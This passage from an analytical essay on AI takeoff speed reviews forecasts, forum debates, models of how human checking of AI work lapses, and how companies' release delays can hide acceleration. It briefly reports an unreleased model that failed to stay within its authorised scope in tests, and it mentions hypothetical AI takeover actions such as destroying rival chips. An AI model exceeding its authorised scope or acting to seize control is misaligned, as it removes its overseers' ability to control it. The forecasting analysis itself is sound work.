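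He also admitted that evidence of this kind can only favour his side. If Alice thinks the world will end on a particular day and Bob thinks it could end on any day before then, every quiet day counts slightly against Bob, even if he is right.

Christiano seems right that a view of takeoff has to put some limit on what comes before it, but the size of the update depends on probabilities he attributed to other people. The evidence counts against anyone who expected ten people in a basement to build AGI in a world that had hardly heard of AI, but it is almost no evidence against someone who put the limit between \$1 trillion and \$10 trillion. The two companies' revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, which is somewhat over \$100 trillion a year.

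The two men also measured takeoff from different starting points. The researcher called his own view "probably fast takeoff" because he expected less than two years between widespread knowledge of how to build AGI and a singularity. Years of profitable language models before that point wouldn't count toward the length of his takeoff.

### The bet on Christiano's test

In 2024, shortly before Arnold wrote his post against the word "slow", a commenter told him that slow takeoff had largely won the debate. Another commenter disagreed, writing that nobody had expected sudden change until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. He found the smooth progress so far "mildly surprising", but didn't think it settled much, because the two sides disagreed about what would happen after that point.

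He offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false, including the prediction that output would double over four years before it doubled in one. If he meant staking two dollars to win one, he must have thought this at least two-thirds likely. He argued that AI was becoming more capable much faster than it was producing economic value, and he expected the difference to grow once AI automated research. He admitted that the details would be hard to arrange, since nobody would be alive to pay him in some of the futures where he won.

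His phrase "mildly surprising" describes the value of the evidence better than either side's claim of victory. Suppose gradualists had given progress this smooth a 95 percent chance and fast-takeoff forecasters had given it 70 percent. Someone who began with a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff should then lower that estimate to 24 percent. If both sides had given smooth progress the same chance, seeing it would be no reason to change the estimate.

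The first commenter replied that AI was already doing AI research. It helped design chips, wrote code and generated training data, and he guessed that it was closer to automating 20 percent of his work than 1 percent. He couldn't imagine everything suddenly changing as automation went from 99.99 percent to 100 percent. His opponent agreed that a tiny bit of this was happening, but thought the share of code AI writes was a poor measure of how much research it does.

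Research could still speed up sharply without crossing any special threshold, because its pace depends on the share of the work that people still have to do. Automating the first 20 percent makes research 1.25 times as fast. Going from 99 to 99.99 percent makes it another hundred times as fast, unless something else, such as the supply of chips, limits it first. The early stages of automation are therefore compatible with almost any pace in the final stages.

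Arnold thought it was still worth conceding that the world would already contain a lot of AI by the time AI could improve itself, whatever happened after that. He didn't think most people had imagined this in 2010, and it would affect strategy even if the later curve turned out to be sharp. Another participant agreed that AI was already present but didn't think this mattered much for takeoff speed. People who expected a sudden takeoff had made claims about self-improvement with little or no human involvement, and hadn't denied that earlier systems would be useful. At the time, Arnold guessed that AI tools had made coding only 5 or 10 percent faster, and he expected AI to start contributing meaningfully to research within a year or so.

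### Village idiot to Einstein

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had been wrong about a different stretch of the curve. His 2008 scale of intelligence, which had no units, put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with a vast space above them. When a Twitter user wrote that the tiny gap between the two had proved completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated it, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had spent less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years, in that gap, and that it had arguably only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

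Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, shared the exchange on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being very wrong about AI, and he thought they had never publicly faced up to it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant. Scholl had understood the chart as a claim about how much room there is above human intelligence, and he thought nothing since 2008 was evidence about that. Shlegeris said he had been sloppy and withdrew the criticism.

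Yudkowsky then joined in and told Shlegeris there was no need to take anything back. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but said his concession was not about the size of the space above Einstein.

So the concession is about clock time and, like Collier's version of the same point, mostly covers the years before the gap to superintelligence. It still matters, because the old forecasts were of much faster change than some newcomers realise. A former MIRI employee in the thread remembered Yudkowsky predicting that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Years of models that are useful but can't overpower humanity are strong evidence against that. But another reader wrote that even ten years between the two levels would make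 the capability curve close to vertical.

Several people suspected that AI had crossed the human range slowly because of how developers build language models. One suggested that a model can make up for mediocre intelligence with a huge amount of knowledge, and that performance improves more gradually with knowledge than with intelligence. Another argued that training a model to imitate human writing takes it from nothing to roughly human level in months, but that getting further takes years because the internet doesn't contain enough examples of brilliant people at work. An AI built on different principles might not slow down at the same place, so the slow crossing might be a poor guide to how it would progress.

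A commenter who appeared to be Ryan Greenblatt objected that there was no sign of a slowdown, and that METR's time horizon had, if anything, risen faster after developers stopped relying so heavily on imitation. Another commenter thought the two sides agreed about the facts but were using different time spans. Ability goes from zero to human level in months within a single training run, which looks sudden, but the same technology has improved quite steadily for years from one released model to the next.

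Returns to effective compute could also change at higher levels. One forum user estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. If the distance from village idiot to Einstein is six standard deviations, crossing it takes a millionfold increase, or six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The user thought it unlikely but plausible that a tenfold increase would one day bring four to six standard deviations. If it brought five, crossing the same distance would take a 16-fold increase, or about 14 months at the same growth rate.

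Scholl also asked whether anything had happened that should change people's minds about takeoff speed. It seemed to Scholl that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started, so there had been little chance to find out whether it would be slow. Someone replied that takeoff had begun, but in a form nobody had modelled, with systems that beat most people at some things, fail at others and are already speeding up programming and mathematics.

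Scholl's answer was that this would make it a fast takeoff, because weaker AI had clearly not yet transformed the world of 2025 in the way Christiano expected. Anyone who thinks takeoff is under way, or expects superintelligence in the next few years, is therefore predicting roughly what Christiano would call fast. (Scholl himself expected neither.)

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the first one-year doubling of output begins in January 2029. If output grew 2.8 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by an average of 38 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 to pass Christiano's test. A forecaster who expects Epoch's index to stay straight until 2029 would still be predicting a fast takeoff, unless they also expect this unprecedented growth.

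One participant reread the 2021 debate and thought Christiano looked mildly better than Yudkowsky, because Christiano had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and smoother progress in coding. But Yudkowsky had won their bet on whether AI would soon perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had also mostly declined to make confident predictions, so there were fewer to judge him by.

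### Clocks that are still running

Until superintelligence arrives, people can at most measure how long the gap has lasted so far, which depends on when they say it began. If takeoff began when AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, it has already lasted more than two years, which is too long for a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. If takeoff begins when AI can do all of AI research, it hasn't started yet, and the record so far is as consistent with a takeoff of three days as with one of 30 years.

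The point at which AI doubles the pace of AI research falls between these. METR's researchers found very roughly that speedup inside Anthropic, so this clock may have started recently. Epoch's index showed no new doubling up to September. The two findings may not conflict, because METR's concerns one company and Epoch's index had already risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

The two sides' views can be tested as AI takes over more of the research. If Epoch's index keeps gaining about 15 points a year while AI goes from doing a fifth of the research to doing most of it, forecasters who predicted a break at that stage will have been wrong. If the index starts gaining 15 points a month, gradualists will need to show that the earlier steps lasted long enough for people to make use of them.

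Such a change may take a while to confirm. Epoch's analysis of the bend in April 2024 used data up to December 2025, 20 months later. A tenfold acceleration would be noticeable much sooner than a 90 percent one, perhaps after one or two new models. But at ten times the current pace, two months would bring as much progress as those 20 months did.

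## How a sudden transition can go unseen from outside

A public chart of AI progress could stay on trend during an abrupt transition. AI's effects may depend on thresholds that the chart doesn't mark, and physical technology may change long after AI's cognitive abilities do. A new kind of AI may overtake the kind people are plotting, or companies may keep their best models to themselves. These can happen together, but they aren't equally likely, and they are sudden in different senses.

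### Steady ability, abrupt effects

The commenter who distinguished "economic" from "atomic" takeoffs in the 2024 thread doubted that smooth benchmarks supported Christiano's view. In the commenter's account, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected that AI would eventually do something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus or destroying every AI chip it doesn't control. Christiano thought AI would probably transform the economy first, and Yudkowsky thought it might.

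Steady progress on a benchmark can't settle this, because it doesn't show what score is high enough for either kind of takeoff. The commenter thought the evidence, if anything, favoured Yudkowsky, because developers were improving models faster than businesses could put them to use. OpenAI's o1 was already "PhD level" in many fields, but a newer model seemed likely to make it obsolete before it replaced much human labour.

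A threshold for replacing workers is easier to calculate than one for taking over the world. According to an argument that forum users discussed in 2025, people have to check AI's work as long as mistakes are costly. As AI improves, the cost of a task falls towards the cost of checking it and stays near that level for a long time. When AI becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking, the need for human labour disappears almost immediately.

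Suppose a task takes a person ten hours at \$100 an hour. An AI can do it for \$10, and a person needs two hours to check the result and another ten to redo it if it is wrong. A mistake that nobody catches costs \$10,000. If the AI gets a fraction $e$ of tasks wrong, the average cost in dollars is

$$10 + 200 + 1{,}000e$$

with checking and

$$10 + 10{,}000e$$

without it. Checking is worthwhile as long as the AI gets more than 2.2 percent of tasks wrong. Here is what happens if the error rate halves every year.

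| Year | Error rate | Lowest cost per task | Human hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | \$710 | 7 |
| 1 | 25 percent | \$460 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 percent | \$335 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 percent | \$273 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 percent | \$241 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 percent | \$166 | 0 |

The improvement in year four saves about 20 minutes of human work per task. The improvement in year five saves all of the remaining 2.3 hours, although the error rate has only halved again. Both methods cost \$232 at the threshold, so the cost curve changes slope there but doesn't jump. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses a more general model and predicts almost no adoption for a while and then rapid adoption, triggered by better AI, lower costs or a regulator's approval.

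Companies may stop checking AI's work much sooner than they should. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating tasks is falling exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. Firms then have an incentive to use unchecked AI whenever other people bear enough of the risk. If the firm in the example paid for only a quarter of the damage from its mistakes, it would stop checking in year two. The mistakes would cost an average of \$1,250 per task, more than paying a person to do the work.

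People checking for mistakes also miss a larger share of them as mistakes become rarer, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). If they caught only half the mistakes in the example, checking would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell to 4.4 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar threshold without considering wages. In its model, people don't properly account for how much an AI's information overlaps with their own, so a sufficiently capable AI makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help.

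Other considerations make a cliff less likely. *LLM verification* (2025) points out that language models are becoming better referees as well as better authors. If AI tools also halved people's checking time each year, checking would always be worthwhile in the example, and human labour would fall from 7 hours to 3.5, then 1.75, and so on, without a cliff. Where a person is accountable for the result, as *Flow-by-Flow* assumes, somebody has to keep checking however good the AI is.

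Oversight can also decline gradually. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software can do 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent gets done. If AI then produces twice as much work and the number of human checkers stays the same, the share of checking that gets done falls to 40 percent.

Tasks also differ in how much their mistakes cost. Checking is worthwhile until year eight if an uncaught mistake costs \$100,000 instead of \$10,000, and until year 12 if it costs \$1 million. Human labour could therefore decline gradually across an economy with many different tasks, even if it ended abruptly in each one.

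A sudden drop in human labour is more plausible in AI research at a single company, where one employer can decide to stop checking many similar tasks all at the same time. If human time limits the pace of research, cutting ten hours of human work to 2.3 makes research about four times as fast, and cutting the last 2.3 hours removes that limit. Research could then speed up suddenly, even though capability had risen smoothly until that point. The time left before superintelligence would depend on what limited research next.

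### Physical technology changes last

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors forecast, prefers to judge takeoff by progress in physical technology. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress these fields would make in each calendar year, measured by their average pace over the past 20 years.

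On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI that automates AI research spends months improving itself until it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but the resulting AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities in this scenario would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She plots physical technology because it better shows how the takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

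A smooth curve can easily go unnoticed in this way. Suppose people make one year of physical progress every year, and AI adds an amount that starts at a thousandth of that and doubles every month. After eight months, physical technology is advancing at 1.26 times its usual rate, which people could easily miss. After 12 months it is advancing at about five times that rate, and after 16 months at about 66 times. AI's contribution has doubled every month throughout, but at first it was too small to notice next to human progress.

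Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* draws a related distinction between capabilities takeoff, how quickly AI improves, and impact takeoff, how quickly its effects on the world grow. If capabilities takeoff happens much earlier than impact takeoff, outsiders may misjudge who is ahead. A country with a six-month lead in AI would seem only slightly ahead until it used that lead to build weapons centuries more advanced than anyone else's.

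Cotra also describes a slow-takeoff view, in which AI can't improve itself explosively until it has also automated the physical side of the AI industry. On this view, people would see physical signs of the takeoff before AI could do all the work of scientists, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. She suspects most people sceptical of the risks expect no takeoff at all, because they think automating science would speed it up only modestly or merely prevent stagnation.

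These views differ mainly on how much of physical research a better mind can speed up. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, June 2025), Greenblatt tried to estimate how good that mind might be. He guesses that a company that has just automated AI research could run the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. His median estimate is that effective compute would then grow a millionfold in a year, or about five years of ordinary progress. If the company used those gains to run more AIs and make them faster and smarter, it would have about 20 million researchers working 200 times as fast as people, each far better than any human.

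Greenblatt says he is very uncertain, but he estimates about a 50 percent chance that within another year these systems could transform technology as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) would. Cotra and Piper similarly argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might develop vastly superhuman systems in less than a year.

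Neither estimate gives much support to a transformation of physical technology in days. If developing a material takes ten rounds of experiments and each round takes three weeks, the work takes at least 30 weeks, however quickly an AI can think between rounds. A better AI might need fewer rounds or replace some of them with simulations, but it would have to do this in almost every field to produce centuries of progress in a few days. A year of apparent calm followed by a few years of upheaval is easier to defend.

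In Cotra's fast takeoff, cognitive ability rises smoothly, but only months separate automated AI research from superintelligence. Outsiders who watch factories and new products would see the sharpest change after superintelligence existed, so they couldn't use that change as a warning.

### Progress on a curve nobody is watching

In both of those cases, AI can improve steadily along its present path. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent, however much they are scaled up. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that works more like the human cortex, which he thinks researchers will eventually discover. One basic brain design lets people learn farming, science and rocketry, though evolution didn't prepare them for any of these, and nobody yet knows how to reproduce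 that ability.

Byrnes expects such an AI to need very little computing power. Training one as capable and fast as a human might take a single gaming graphics card. He thinks getting from a seemingly irrelevant version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says AI 2027 assumed millions of person-years to cross the same range with language models. He guesses the transition would take zero to two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass through the whole range, perhaps within a week.

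This would be a sharp takeoff without recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary researchers could cross the gap quickly. AI might speed up the last part, but Byrnes thinks most of the transition would be over by the time AI was good enough to help.

Outsiders might not notice a new kind of AI because language models are already so useful. It would attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models couldn't. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. Most of the research would therefore come before the AI looked impressive. Its developers would also have little reason to sell an early version, since they wouldn't need revenue to pay for computing power and could spend their time improving it.

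Suppose language models score 100 on some scale and gain one point a month, while a new method starts at zero and gains ten points a month. For about 11 months language models have the best score, and a chart of the best score looks normal. Then the new method overtakes them, and the best score starts rising ten times as fast. The line on the chart bends sharply at that point but doesn't jump. Christiano's defence of predictability would work if people plotted both methods' scores, but nobody would plot the new method's if they considered it a minor research project.

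Gap definitions are difficult to apply here because measuring from the first transformative AI of any kind can overstate how long researchers have to study the kind that becomes superintelligent. If language models transform research in 2027 and a brain-like AI becomes superintelligent in 2040, the gap is 13 years. But if researchers first take brain-like AI seriously in 2039, they have at most two years to study it.

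A commenter who appears to be Greenblatt replied that the basement version of the story has about a 3 percent chance of happening. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. His estimate assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that governments or companies aren't deliberately holding progress back for a long period. He said he might go slightly higher in a real forecast, out of deference to people who find the story more likely.

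He was less dismissive of jumps in general. He put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10 percent before AI could fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thought people working on AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. A two-year advance would still be far too small to count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year rule.

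Like Christiano, he argued mainly that crude versions of a technology come before good ones. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will probably get a less efficient version of the same algorithm working on a huge cluster. He expected this earlier version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-card version existed. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would make the new method part of the existing trend.

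He didn't think a simple idea would necessarily be quick to develop either. One could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, but developing it took years of research. AI also took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Judging by AlphaZero, he estimated that going from a skilled human's level to strongly superhuman might take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

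Byrnes agreed that there will be crude versions, but he thinks they will do nothing impressive until the work is almost finished. Another participant objected that evolution improves brains through small changes, each of which must be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine about 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them could be useful but limited. Someone else pointed out that people copying a brain needn't follow the order in which it evolved. If you copy a modern steam engine one part at a time, it may not run until you add the last part.

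The steam-engine example is the best defence of a hidden, sudden breakthrough, but it only explains why an incomplete copy might fail, not why the first complete copy would be efficient enough to run on a gaming graphics card. If the first working version is inefficient, whoever has the most computing power will probably be the first to get something useful out of it.

Well-funded researchers are already looking for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that scaling shows little sign of stopping, but that Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, two of the field's leading figures, think it won't be enough. Their involvement makes it less likely that a new method would stay with a small, obscure team. Takeoff could still be fast, because a company could test a promising method on 1 percent of its chips and then move it to all of them.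 That hundredfold increase in computation is within Greenblatt's range for going from skilled human to strongly superhuman.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives existing data centres as a reason to expect a new method to catch on quickly. The transformer, the design behind language models, came five years before ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. The essay still expects a new method to start roughly where language models stall and continue at the same rate, because companies will have little reason to switch while scaling still works. This is plausible if the new method works much like the old one, but there is no obvious reason for progress to continue at the old rate if the new method learns far more from the same computation.

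The essay also estimates how soon a new method might arrive, using the rule of thumb that something that has lasted $t$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{s}{t+s}$$

of ending within the next $s$ years. Nine years after the transformer, there would be a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years for his own scenario. The rule uses no information about the research itself, so it mainly shows that one can't assume a new method is decades away.

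Greenblatt thought the enormous investment in AI was evidence against Byrnes's view that takeoff will be sudden, because such investment would be expected before a more gradual takeoff but not before a sudden one. He put the strength of this evidence at roughly 2:1. At that ratio, someone who began with even odds would lower the chance of a sudden takeoff to about 33 percent, and someone who began at 90 percent would lower it to about 82 percent.

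In the takeoff Byrnes describes, the capability curve is sudden if one plots the best AI of any kind, and smooth only if one plots language models alone. The gap to superintelligence is short if measured from when the new method becomes relevant.

### Models that outsiders don't see

Companies can make steady progress look abrupt without any new algorithm by choosing when to show their work. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier that month, Axios had reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so most people can't see how good the model is at them.

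In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A chart of published results would show a huge spike on one day, but the model may have produced them steadily over a much longer period. The spike would therefore be weak evidence of how quickly the model improved.

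A constant delay doesn't change the shape of the curve. If a company releases every model six months after finishing it, outsiders see the internal curve six months late. A growing delay can hide an acceleration, though. If $C(t)$ is the capability of the best internal model and $D(t)$ is the delay, public capability is $C(t - D(t))$, and it rises at the rate

$$C'(t - D(t)) \times (1 - D'(t))$$

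Suppose progress inside the company becomes twice as fast, and the delay before public release grows by half a month every month. The public curve then stays exactly on its old trend. After a year, the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones by what used to be a year of progress.

Hiding a much larger acceleration is harder. If internal progress were 12 times as fast, the delay would have to grow by 11 months a year to keep the public curve on trend. The company would have almost stopped releasing its advances while its competitors kept selling theirs. It could do this for a few months for safety or security reasons, and a short takeoff might take no longer than that. But a public trend that continues for years is fairly good evidence against an acceleration that large.

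Even a constant delay in announcements reduces the time people have to respond. Suppose an AI company automates its research in January and builds a superintelligence in December, but announces each milestone eight months late. Outsiders learn about the automation in September. They may think the transition has just begun, when superintelligence is three months away. The announcements are still 11 months apart, so outsiders could work out the correct length of the takeoff, but only after the second announcement.

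Anthropic has published some figures that show more of what is happening inside the company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" under 1 percent of its AI research and development work in February and 26 percent in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This kind of measure can also exaggerate how abrupt a change is. If Claude's contribution to many projects rose from just below the threshold for leading them to just above it, the share it led would jump even though its contribution to each project had grown only slightly.

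Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings can be reconciled, because by the formula used earlier for automated research, automating 26 percent of the work makes research only about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would take 50 percent. Supervision reduces the speedup, while Claude's help with the other 74 percent of the work increases it.

METR later estimated a very roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, but the estimate is loose enough that the actual speedup could have been somewhat less than twofold, or twofold but too recent for Anthropic to call sustained. Neither finding suggests that Anthropic was already hiding an intelligence explosion. In 2026, outsiders seem to have missed mostly a moderate acceleration and some restricted abilities, which looked more sudden to them than they were.

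The next few steps could be much larger. Between February and August, the odds that Claude led a given piece of work grew at least 35-fold. If they grew 35-fold again in the next six months, Claude would lead about 92 percent of the work and, by the same calculation, research would be 13 times as fast. Two measurements are far too few to establish a trend, and the remaining work may be harder to automate or may depend on experiments that take a fixed time to run. But if research did speed up this much, Anthropic could see the change in its own records well before it released the resulting models.
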